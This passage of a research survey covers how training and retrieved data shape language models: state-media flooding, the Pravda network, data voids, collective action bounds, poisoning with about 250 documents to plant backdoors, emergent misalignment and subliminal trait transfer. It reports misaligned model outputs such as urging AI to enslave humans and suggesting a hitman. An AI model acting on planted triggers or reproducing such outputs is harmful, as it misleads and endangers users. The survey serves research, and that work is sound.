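A government can also outweigh a rival in foreign-language text by publishing more of it. Li and colleagues sampled articles from controlled outlets and found 215,984 in English from Russia and 4,066 from Ukraine. For most English-language topics about Crimea, 95–99% of the facts came from the Russian side, which described the peninsula as having rejoined Russia, while Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia had annexed it. In Russian and Ukrainian, the two sides' coverage was much closer in size. Other people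 have also written an enormous amount about Crimea in English, so the Russian articles are a much smaller part of a model's training text on the subject than this comparison suggests.

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have most influence when it produces a lot of text, phrases its main ideas consistently and uses a language that is scarce in training data and spoken mainly in one country. When they asked models about vaccination schedules, they found signs of similar influence from public health bodies. These bodies' text reaches the model in the same way as a government script, though few people would object to a model learning a country's vaccination schedule from its health ministry.

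Text can influence a model even if nobody wrote it for that purpose. Waight and her co-authors say in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that they have no evidence that governments were deliberately trying to influence models in the past. Chinese officials chose the wording of the scripts for human readers, so they influenced the models without controlling them. Now that the effect is public, officials have a reason to write for models as well.

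### Text learned in training and text found by a search

Many chatbots also search the web when someone asks a question and add the pages they find to the model's input. Like the stored memories described earlier, these pages can change an answer without altering the model's weights. If the publisher deletes a page, later searches will miss it, but a model that learned from the page in pretraining keeps what it learned until the developer retrains or replaces it.

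Li and colleagues tested the effect of retrieval alone. They gave four models either Wikipedia articles or state media, then asked which country various disputed territories belong to, using 720 questions in different languages. State media lowered agreement with Wikipedia's account in 8 of 16 comparisons and raised it in 2, whereas Wikipedia articles raised it in 7 of 8. Agreement with Wikipedia is an imperfect measure of accuracy, and it favours models that were given its articles. But the models' weights stayed the same, so the retrieved text must have caused the changes.

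The models' answers about a disputed territory differed most between languages when they were given English articles from the country whose language the question was in. The answers became more consistent when the models were given articles from all the countries claiming the territory. A search service can therefore reduce one government's influence by changing which pages it retrieves, without retraining the model.

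Free availability matters for retrieval too. FDD (2026), a US think tank, argues that chatbots often send readers to state media because many prominent Western outlets charge for access or block AI companies' crawlers. In July 2026 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims favourable to China. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, report that the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English, and attribute the gap to differences in the sources and systems they rely on. Waight and colleagues found a similar pattern, but retrieval could have produced much of the gap in NewsGuard's test.

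### The Pravda network

The best-known case of possible deliberate flooding is the Pravda network, also called Portal Kombat, a group of websites that spread pro-Russian material. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model whose developers filtered out the network's sites, reports that the French government agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024 and that later investigations found it published more than 3.6 million articles that year. Estimates of its size range from about 150 sites to more than 190. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network collects material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and writes nothing original.

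Investigators agree much less on what the network is for. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, suggested in early 2025 that the network's real audience was AI systems and called the practice "LLM grooming". *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, written by the people who coined the term and published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes a "potential intent" to make chatbots reproduce propaganda. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* is less cautious and states as fact that the network's content enters the training data of major chatbots.

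Much of the concern comes from a NewsGuard test in March 2025, in which ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false narratives about a third of the time. But a chatbot's answer alone doesn't show whether a claim came from its training or from a search. Meduza (2025) quotes NewsGuard as writing that the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", which is different from changing their weights.

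*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation. A data void is a subject on which few reliable pages exist, so a search returns whatever is available, even from poor sources. The researchers put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, according to a summary by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). The researchers concluded that such references reflect gaps in the available information and found little evidence of grooming.

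The 33% and 5% figures could both be right. NewsGuard chose false claims that the network had spread, while Alyukov and colleagues asked about a different set of narratives and describe their study as small-scale. Neither figure estimates how often an ordinary user would encounter such a claim, but the 5% figure does suggest that the network has not broadly changed chatbots' answers about Russia.

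A lack of good sources also doesn't rule out manipulation, because it helps explain why a chatbot cites a poor page but not why somebody published it. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) treats data voids as something an attacker can create on purpose, by publishing pages for queries that have few other results. The attacker needs no access to the model or the search engine. On this view, the Pravda network might well be trying to influence chatbots, and succeeding mainly where nobody else has written about the claim.

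Showing that the network has affected training would take different evidence. A researcher could ask the same questions with the search tool switched off. If the false claims disappeared, retrieval would be the likely cause. If they remained, the model must have learned them in training, but possibly from the Russian state media that the network copies. FineWeb and FineWeb-2 contain about 14.5 million Russian state-media pages, four times the number of articles the network published in 2024. Testing for memorised phrases would not distinguish the two sources either, because the network copies its wording from those media.

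The network probably has a limited effect on training in large languages, where models have plenty of other text and deduplication removes some of its copied articles. It may have more effect in small languages. The network publishes in many languages, and a translated article is not a duplicate of the Russian original. In a language with little news online, a few thousand such articles could be a sizeable share of the training text about the war in Ukraine.

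## Groups that plant or withhold training examples

Governments got their wording into language models by publishing it on a huge scale, mostly for human readers. A group that sets out to change a model may need far less data, because it can pick a behaviour that other people's examples barely affect. Contributors can also pressure a developer by withdrawing their data, though this usually requires many more people.

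### How many contributors a group needs

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, worked out how large such a group has to be to succeed. In their setup, a firm trains a classifier on one example from each contributor, and a fraction α of the contributors form a collective. Each member adds the same unusual mark, or signal, to their example and gives it a label that the group has chosen. Video makers, for instance, might add an invisible watermark to their videos and label them as high quality. The group wants the trained model to give the chosen label to anything that carries the mark. The group's success rate is the share of new, marked inputs that receive that label.

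The critical mass for a target success rate $S^*$ is the smallest fraction of contributors that can achieve it. Hardt and colleagues proved an upper bound on this fraction, $\alpha^*$:

$$\alpha^{*} \le \frac{\Delta\,\xi}{1 - S^{*} - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon} + \Delta\,\xi}$$

Here ξ is the share of ordinary examples that already carry the mark, and Δ measures how strongly those examples conflict with the chosen label. Δ is the largest gap, across all marked inputs, between the probability of the input's most common label and the probability of the chosen label. It is 0 if the chosen label is already the most common one for every marked input, and 1 if some marked input always has a different label.

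The last symbol, ε, measures how far the firm's model falls short of the best possible classifier for its data. If ε is 0, the model gives every input its most common label in that data. If ε is larger, the model gives each input the label that is most common under a slightly different distribution, in which the probability of any event differs by at most ε.

Suppose Δ is 1, ε is 0 and the group wants 90% success. If 0.1% of ordinary examples carry the mark, the bound is 0.001/(0.1 + 0.001), or about 1% of contributors. If 0.01% carry it, the bound is about 0.1%.

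Only ordinary examples that have the mark count against the group. Suppose there are 100,000 contributors, and a group of 990 plants 990 marked examples. About 99 of the other contributors have the mark by chance. In the worst case, each of these cancels one planted example, so the group fails on at most a tenth of marked inputs. To keep failures that low, the group needs ten planted examples for every ordinary one with the mark, regardless of the 98,900 or so examples without it.

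A more common mark or a more ambitious target makes the task much harder:

| Ordinary examples with the mark | Group that guarantees 90% success | Group that guarantees 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.99% | 9.1% |
| 0.01% | 0.10% | 0.99% |

A group may succeed with fewer members than the bound gives. In the lender's data, 1% of records had the contested profile and the officers had split 55 to 45, so Δ is 0.1. For 90% success in turning the model against the profile, the bound gives about 100 extra refusals, but 11 would be enough. The bound is higher because it covers cases with many marked inputs, where ordinary examples may fall in the places that hurt the group most. The lender's profile is a single input, so the group either changes the model's decision on it or doesn't.

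Hardt and colleagues corrected the role of ε in a 2024 revision. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, restate the result in a form that leads to

$$\alpha^{*} \le \frac{\xi K}{1 - S^{*} + \xi K}, \qquad K = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\Delta + \varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The two bounds agree when ε is 0, so the figures above still hold. With ε at 0.05 and a mark in 0.1% of ordinary examples, the original formula gives a bound of 2.1% of contributors and the restated one gives 1.1%. An imperfect model therefore protects the firm less than the original formula implied.

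### Marked résumés

Hardt and colleagues tested their theory on 29,783 résumés from a platform for freelancers. They trained a small language model to tag each résumé with up to ten IT skills, using 25,000 résumés for training and the rest for testing. They trained the model more than 2,000 times under different conditions. In the main experiment, they added an inconspicuous mark to some of the training résumés and changed the labels on those résumés to a target occupation, such as web developer. Altering fewer than 100 résumés was enough to make the model almost always give marked résumés the target label.

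Freelancers can edit their own résumés but may be unable to change the labels. When the researchers altered only the text, they had to edit about 10% of the résumés that already had the target label, or 1% to 5% of the whole set, depending on the occupation. The model then reliably included the target among a marked résumé's skills, but didn't reliably rank it first.

The theory accounts for this difficulty. Members whose examples have some other label can no longer help, so success depends on $p$, the lowest probability with which any input has the chosen label in ordinary data. With ε at 0, the critical mass is at most

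$$\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{\xi}{1-S^{*}}$$

If $p$ is 0.1 and 0.01% of ordinary examples carry the mark, a group may need 0.9% of contributors to reach 90% success, nine times as many as when members can choose their labels. When Hardt and colleagues randomised some of the training labels, which raises $p$, the text-only method became much better at controlling the top prediction.

Longer training made the group more successful too. A model that fits its data more closely also fits the planted examples more closely, so a developer cannot expect ordinary improvements in training to remove the problem.

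Hardt and colleagues conclude that very small groups can exert "significant control" over a platform's learning algorithm. The freelancers would certainly have more than influence, because they choose the result and bring it about. But they choose it only for résumés that carry their mark, and if they fail, they can only alter more data and wait for the firm to train again. If the firm finds the marked résumés, it can retrain without them.

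A group that could see the model at every training step, like the controller in Zhu's account, would have much more control. Hardt and colleagues proved that it could steer the model to any target, provided that ordinary data has only a weak opposing effect along the way. A group can have this access in federated learning, where many people's devices each train a shared model on their own data. People who submit résumés or write web pages don't normally see a model's weights while it trains.

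### Making a model ignore something

A group may want a model to stop using some piece of information. Loan applicants, for example, might want the lender's model to ignore their postcodes. Under the strategy that Hardt and colleagues propose, members leave their details unchanged but replace the recorded decision with whichever decision would be most likely if nobody knew the postcode. Let τ be the average amount by which knowing the postcode changes the probability of a decision. With ε at 0, the critical mass is then at most

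$$\frac{\tau}{\tfrac{1}{2}(1-S^{*}) + \tau}$$

If postcodes change the probability by one percentage point on average, a 90% success rate may require 17% of applicants to take part. If they change it by five points, it may require half.

Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, find a similar asymmetry for groups that want to break the link between an input and a label. A group that plants a link can choose a mark that hardly anyone else uses, but a group that wants to break an existing link has to outweigh everyone whose data supports that link. People who object to a bias found throughout an archive therefore need far more support than people who want special treatment for their own marked examples.

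They also need to know more about other people's data. To hide the effect of postcodes, members have to estimate which decision would be most likely if postcodes were ignored. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) shows how members can pool their own data to make such estimates and to predict their success before taking any risk. The errors in these estimates shrink with the square root of the number of members. If 100 members estimate how common something is, they can be 95% confident that the true share is no more than about 12 percentage points above their estimate. For 10,000 members, the margin is about 1.2 points.

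Those 100 people could be 1% of a platform with 10,000 users, and the group of 10,000 could be 1% of a platform with a million. The larger group can plan much better even though its share is the same, so Gauthier and colleagues suggest that larger platforms may be more vulnerable. They also found that success rises in steps as a group grows, because each marked input has its own resistance. A group just below a step could gain a lot from a few new members, while another group might recruit many people and gain nothing.

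### Mistakes and rival groups

Everything so far assumes that members follow instructions. Suppose 20% of them add the right mark but attach the wrong label. There is then one contradictory example for every four correct ones, which can lower the guaranteed success rate by 25 percentage points under the bound in *Sync or Sink*. If the same people instead used a wrong mark that had nothing in common with the right one, the group would lose only their contribution.

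Karan, Vincent and colleagues tested mistakes of this kind on the résumé data. In the worst cases, success fell from nearly 100% to under 60%. A group making up 0.25% of contributors, 10% of whom made mistakes, did better than a group making up 0.5%, 40% of whom made mistakes. The larger group still had more members who got it right (0.30% of all contributors, compared with 0.225%), so the mistakes must have actively reduced its success.

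Separate groups can also undermine each other without knowing it. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, 2025), two groups added different marks to the same set of résumés, each aiming for a different occupation. Either group could succeed almost every time on its own, but when both acted, success could fall to about 25%. This was probably because the software that splits text into tokens treated the two unfamiliar marks as identical, so the groups contradicted each other. With a different pair of marks that the software could tell apart, the groups slightly helped each other when few people took part.

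The same researchers simulated groups of 10 to 50 people who changed their film ratings to affect a recommendation system. Two groups that promoted different films helped each other. But a group that promoted films and a group that demoted other films made each other less effective, which neither would have had an obvious reason to expect, since the researchers had formed them from people with very different tastes.

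Battiloro and colleagues extended the theory to any number of groups. Suppose four groups each have 1% of contributors. If all four attach the same label to the same marks, they are as strong as a single group with 4%. If their marks don't overlap, each is only as strong as a single group with 1%. If they attach different labels to the same marks, none has any guarantee of success. In a simulation where four groups together held 40% of 500,000 records, the average guaranteed success rate was 97% when groups of similar size agreed on a label, and close to zero when they chose different ones. Social movements often consist of loosely connected groups, so they probably need more contributors than the tiny critical masses in the original theory.

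### A fixed number of documents

Planting examples to change what a model learns is a form of data poisoning. If the planted behaviour appears only when a particular cue is present, it is called a backdoor. Earlier research on language models often assumed that an attacker controls a percentage of the training corpus, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

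Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 planted documents could be enough to teach a model to produce gibberish after a cue and write normally otherwise. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more text, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through each corpus. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. These made up 0.0035% of the tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

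Gibberish could disrupt a service, but it is about the simplest behaviour anyone could plant. In smaller experiments, the researchers taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German after a cue. They also used fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller data set, to make finished models comply with harmful requests when a cue was present. In both cases, the number of planted examples mattered far more than their share of the training data. For one model, this held as the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. The hostile user ratings described earlier showed a similar pattern.

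If the number of documents needed to poison a model stays about the same as corpora grow, poisoning becomes easier, because a larger corpus offers more places to plant them. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of one widely used pretraining corpus. That is far more than 250 documents, although the estimate doesn't cover how many altered documents would pass a particular developer's filters.

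Their main experiments stopped after pretraining, so they don't show whether the planted behaviour would survive in a finished assistant. Additional training on clean text gradually weakened the switch to German. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did include post-training on clean data, and a behaviour planted in agents survived it when planted text made up 0.1% of the pretraining corpus. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, one variant appeared in only about 1% of tests, in a single training run.

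### Why simple behaviours may need so few examples

The bound on critical mass explains part of the pattern. If a cue never occurs in ordinary text, ξ is 0 and so is the critical mass, however large the corpus is. By that bound, one document would be enough, but 100 were too few in the experiments. The theory describes a firm that knows the exact probabilities in its data, whereas a real model learns through many small adjustments to its weights. Each planted document slightly strengthens the link between the cue and the gibberish, and ordinary documents do little to weaken it because they don't contain the cue.

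On this account, the attacker has to supply enough documents for the model to learn the link, and the amount of other text hardly matters. Souly and colleagues suspect that learning the link takes a certain number of successive adjustments to the model on planted examples. In line with this, they found that an attack needed more planted examples when many were in the same batch, since training adjusts the model only once per batch.

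The number of documents needed to plant a more complex behaviour may not stay fixed as the corpus grows. Someone who wants a model to praise a government has to change its answers to questions that many ordinary pages also address, so ξ is well above 0 and a larger corpus contains more text that counteracts the planted examples. The scripted Chinese news did shift a model's answers after 6,400 articles, but that model had learned from little other Chinese text. A behaviour that has to adapt to circumstances also needs examples from many different circumstances, which 250 copies of one response would not provide. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours require more documents, so their figure of 250 is not a general estimate of how many it takes to change a model.

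### Withholding data

People who don't want to alter their data can stop supplying it. In a data strike, users delete their data or leave a service so that the developer has less to train on. Hardt and colleagues trace the idea to Nicholas Vincent and others, who studied data strikes in 2019. Vincent and his co-authors later described a wider set of tactics, called data leverage, in which people reduce, stop, redirect or manipulate what they contribute.

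Much of the theory of collective action treats a group's members as a random sample of all contributors. Such a group changes the mix of training data by planting examples, but if it withholds them, the mix stays the same and the model just has less data. Suppose 40 of the lender's 100 applicants with the contested profile had their records deleted. If approved and refused applicants left in proportion, 33 approvals and 27 refusals would remain, and the model would still approve. Eleven approved applicants could reverse the decision if they left and no one else did, since 44 approvals would remain against 45 refusals, but this would cause people like them to be refused.

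A data strike usually aims to make the model less accurate, which requires a large group. The error in a simple statistical estimate is proportional to one over the square root of the amount of data. Losing 1% of the data raises the error by about 0.5%, losing 10% by about 5%, and losing half by about 41%. Removing 250 typical web pages from a corpus of billions would have no noticeable effect, although planting 250 pages could install a backdoor.

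This calculation assumes that the missing data resembles the rest. A small group can have more power if it holds something that nobody else can supply. If ten newspapers report an election result and one withdraws, a model can still learn the result from the other nine. A withdrawal has even less effect when other sites hold copies of the text, as the spread of official Chinese wording to unofficial sites suggests. The public broadcasters that write in Norwegian Nynorsk have more power because a developer would have trouble replacing their text.

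Publishers withhold text mainly by blocking crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. A site can list unwanted crawlers in a public file called robots.txt, but crawler operators decide whether to obey it. The site can also refuse a crawler's requests or put its articles behind a paywall. None of these measures affects copies already collected. Blocking also gives up influence over models, as it did for independent state media, so a publisher that wants to be paid and wants models to describe the news accurately may have to choose between the two.

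A licensing deal can resolve that conflict. The publisher lets a developer use its text, usually for money, and regains its influence over what the model learns. The developer still controls how much of the text to use and how much weight to give it, unless the contract says otherwise. The price depends partly on how much worse the developer's products would be without the text, so any one of the ten newspapers has little bargaining power alone. All ten could demand much more if they refused together, but each has a reason to settle early, and every settlement means the remaining refusals harm the developer less.

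Hardt and colleagues set out a simple version of this problem. Suppose that joining a group costs each member $c$, that members gain a benefit equal to the success rate $S(\alpha)$, and that people who stay out still receive a fraction γ of that benefit. Joining is worthwhile only if

$$S(\alpha) > \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

If $c$ is 0.1 and outsiders receive 80% of the benefit, a person gains by joining only if the group's success rate is already above 50%. If outsiders receive nothing, the threshold falls to 10%. Data strikes are likely to have this free-rider problem, because strikers give up a service while any concession from the developer may benefit everyone. A group that plants a mark can keep more of the benefit for its members, at least until outsiders learn the mark and copy it.

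Some campaigns combine refusal with new data. Battiloro and colleagues mention #DeclineNow, in which drivers for the delivery company DoorDash turned down low-paid orders to push up the pay its algorithm offered. Each refusal also gave the algorithm evidence that the pay was too low, which may make declining orders more effective than leaving DoorDash.

### What separates a collective from an attacker

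The same equations apply to freelancers who mark their résumés and to a criminal who plants a backdoor. Hardt and colleagues call their approach "decidedly not adversarial" because members of a collective pursue legitimate interests that differ from the firm's. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan and colleagues object to the usual division into attackers and defenders because it implies that every deployed system is worth defending. If a hiring model marks down qualified women, for example, people who manipulate it in the women's favour may be improving it.

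Planting examples can harm people outside the group, even when the group has a legitimate interest. If 100 freelancers get the model to label them as web developers, employers may waste time on applicants who can't do the job, and real web developers may lose work to them. Hardt and colleagues also suggest that a group could use its mark to help vulnerable people get an outcome they would otherwise miss. The method is the same in both cases, so a judgement has to depend on whether the planted label is true or fair and on who is harmed.

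The number of people who agree also matters. In the theory, members alter their own data and each supplies one example, so 100 altered résumés require the consent of 100 people. But one person can publish 250 web pages, so an attacker can act alone where a small number of examples is enough. Even a group of 100 acts without the consent of the other 24,900 people whose résumés train the model.

A group that withholds examples can do so openly, and usually has to, because the developer must know its demands to meet them. A group that plants marked examples needs secrecy, because the developer can remove them once it knows about them. Secrecy makes even a well-meaning group hard to hold to account. It also means a developer who finds a suspicious pattern may be unable to tell from the data whether the people behind it wanted fairer treatment or were committing fraud, and a filter that removes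 the pattern will stop both.

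## Predicting what examples teach and tracing behaviour back to them

Choosing the training data gives a developer control over a model's behaviour only if the developer can predict what the data will teach and, when something goes wrong, find the examples responsible. This condition weakens the objection that developers still control the result because planted documents, official wording and users' ratings affect a model only if a developer decides to train on them.

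### Many models fit the same examples

Suppose a packing company trains a model to recognise ripe tomatoes. In its photos, every ripe tomato is red and large, and every unripe one is green and small. A model that uses only colour and a model that uses only size would both classify every photo correctly. More photos from the same farm would not distinguish the two models, but a small red tomato would, because the colour model would classify it as ripe and the size model as unripe.

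Whether the model counts a small red tomato as ripe depends on its starting weights, which developers usually set at random. Let $x_1$ be 1 for red and 0 for green, let $x_2$ be 1 for large and 0 for small, and let the model score ripeness as $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Any weights that satisfy $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ fit the photos. Because the two features always have the same value in the photos, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. If training starts with $w_1$ at 0.6 and $w_2$ at 0, it ends with 0.8 and 0.2, so a small red tomato scores 0.8 and counts as ripe. If the starting values are swapped, the same tomato scores 0.2 and the company throws it out.

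D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. They tested models for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records, and varied only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights. The models' held-out scores stayed about the same, but their results on stress tests varied in every field. A stress test might compare a model's accuracy across groups of patients, or change one detail of an input and check that the answer stays the same.

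Underspecification can make two models trained the same way behave differently, whereas a flaw in the data gives both the same fault. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer model that relied on surgical ink because doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought cancerous. Any accurate model trained on those pictures would use the ink, so the doctors influenced the result. In the tomato example, neither the farm nor the developer chose which of the possible models the company got.

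The company can fix its problem by adding photos of small red tomatoes, and D'Amour and colleagues suggest that such corrections need not lower held-out accuracy. But someone has to think of small red tomatoes first. A chat assistant receives far more kinds of input than a tomato sorter, and its developer cannot list them all.

### Insecure code and malicious advice

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learned more from its training data than the researchers expected. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help. Each answer contained only code, which had a security flaw and no comment warning the user about it. On new programming requests, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as the researchers had intended.

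The fine-tuned model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband. The researchers asked the model eight open questions many times, had GPT-4o score the answers for harm and discarded incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, meaning harmful ones that its developers did not want, 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment.

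They also trained models on three other data sets. One contained secure code, one taught the model to comply with harmful requests, and one contained the same insecure code but with users who asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. None of these produced similar behaviour. The last comparison is the most informative because only the requests had changed. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intent behind the answers matters as well as their content. A developer who checked only the code could not have told the harmful data set from the harmless one.

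Fine-tuning on number sequences could also make a model misaligned. The researchers told GPT-4o to be evil and misaligned, had it continue 14,927 number sequences, and fine-tuned another copy on the sequences with the instruction removed. The sequences often contained numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 911. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers mainly when a question had the same format as the training data. Models trained on sequences from an ordinary or a helpful GPT-4o never or almost never gave misaligned answers.

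Several changes weaken the effect. Betley and colleagues cite work by other researchers in which broad misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the code was insecure, whereas 250 documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. In the same work, a little further training on harmless examples considerably reduced the misalignment, even when those examples came from another subject. Stopping training early is less promising. In an open model from Alibaba, misalignment began to rise after about 40 training steps, while the model was still learning to write insecure code, so there was no obvious point at which it had learned that skill without also becoming misaligned.

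### Disputes about emergent misalignment

Small rates of misalignment are hard to interpret because harmless training data can produce them too. *Position* (2026), a critique of this kind of research, reports that 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) met the usual definition of misalignment after training on unusual aesthetic preferences, as did 47 of 1,039 (4.5%) after training on scatological preferences. Another team had found a rate of 4.0% after training on deliberately bad code. A rate of about 5% is therefore poor evidence that the training data was malicious. These results don't explain away the 20% rate for GPT-4o, whose comparison models showed nothing similar.

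Researchers also disagree about whether better models are more susceptible. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models and found large differences between them. The two newest, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were the least affected, but there was no steady trend across the full set. All eight models also became less coherent, one by 26.5 percentage points, so some of the apparent misalignment may have been a loss of ability. The researchers trained each model only once on each data set, so a different random seed might have changed the ranking.

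Training on insecure code can make a model malicious. The examples fit both a narrow lesson (write insecure code) and a broad one (harm the user), much as the photos fit both colour and size. Some researchers have found patterns of internal activity, including one they call a "toxic persona", that grow stronger during training on insecure code and then appear in answers on other subjects. Strengthening one such pattern may be an easier way to fit the examples than learning a lesson about code alone. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to explanations that treat the model as a character and argues for studying how the training data resembles other inputs in the model's internal representations. However, it cites an earlier finding that broad misalignment is easier to produce than narrow misalignment.

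Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could partly predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. A developer could use this to look for likely misalignment before fine-tuning, but only on questions it had already thought to test.

### A preference passed on through numbers

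Many developers now train a "student" model on text written by a "teacher" model, a method called distillation. They can filter this text for anything they don't want the student to learn. Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in *Nature* in April 2026 that a trait can pass to the student despite such filtering, an effect they call subliminal learning.

The researchers gave the teacher model a system prompt that made it love owls, for example, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything else and trained a student model on the rest, without the system prompt. According to the publisher's summary, Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), GPT-4.1 students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. The effect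 also occurred when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. Students of a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

The teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers it writes. If the student starts from the same weights, training that makes those numbers more likely can also strengthen the preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reviews more specific explanations. One group found that the effect depends on a few positions in each list where teachers with different favourites would pick different numbers, and that ignoring those positions in training removes most of the effect. Another found that raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of certain numbers, such as "087". A third group argues that the system prompt acts like a steering vector, a fixed set of values added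 to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar vector. These explanations could all be partly right.

### When subliminal learning fails

Other teams had trouble reproducing the effect in open models. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) tested four models and found it in only one, Qwen2.5-7B. It also did not appear for statements of several words, such as "AI is superior to humans". When they gave the teacher its bias through a steering vector instead of a system prompt, the bias passed to students in all four models. Students also became more likely to produce the longer statements, though they still rarely did.

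Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, concluded that the effect depended on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it trains a small addition to the model's weights and leaves the weights themselves unchanged. The rank of the addition limits how many independent ways it can change the model. Using 10,000 lists of numbers, Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at middle ranks and absent when they trained all the weights.

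The effect also depended on the student's own system prompt. In one test, a student of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when given the system prompt used in its training. Without a system prompt, the rate was 12.9%, not far above the 8.9% of a model with no such training. A developer who tested the student without its training prompt could easily miss the preference.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute the conclusion about LoRA. Nief and colleagues had trained every rank with the same step size, which suited some ranks better than others. When Feng and colleagues chose the best step size for each rank, the lowest ranks showed the strongest effect. With about 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, while a student with all its weights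 trained named it 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, however, training all the weights also passed on the preference strongly. Repeating a smaller set of lists many times was much less effective than adding new ones.

These rates come from the step size that produced the strongest preference in each case, so they show what the data can teach rather than what a typical training run would teach. Feng and colleagues attribute the pattern to regularisation, meaning methods that limit how much or how freely training changes a model. They think such limits favour simple changes, and that a liking for cats is a simple change that happens to fit the numbers. Other researchers had used one form of regularisation to keep emergent misalignment narrow, so a developer who adopts it to prevent one unexpected lesson may make another more likely.

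Using a different model as the teacher offers more protection, though not complete protection. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared small open models that shared some features of their training and not others. For each combination, they counted the students that showed a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any student of an unbiased teacher:

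| Teacher and student | Share of students above every control | Median rise in preference among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect was real between unrelated models but usually small. When students learned from the teacher's full list of probabilities for each next word, which carries more information than the words themselves, students that were the same model as the teacher were no longer consistently more affected than others.

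Scrambling the data is also an uncertain defence. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier results in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher used each number. Between 40% and 92% of the effect remained in Pythia models, and between 5% and 36% in OLMo models.

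*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student sometimes acquires a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own, so testing only for the teacher's trait can miss the stronger effect. It may be better to examine the data before using it. Morgulis and Hewitt fitted a steering vector to the teacher's numbers without changing the student's weights. The fitted vector closely matched the one they had used to bias the teacher, and another model could accurately describe the bias from text generated with the fitted vector. But because they had made the data with a steering vector, the method may work less well on ordinary model-written text.

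Someone who can instruct a teacher model can therefore pass on a preference through data in which a reader would not recognise it. That gives them more control than most data sources have, if the developer trains a closely related model in a suitable way. Feng and colleagues advise anyone checking model-written data to consider how a developer will train on it, because a model may learn a strong preference from the same lists in one training run and almost nothing in another.

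### Leave-one-out influence

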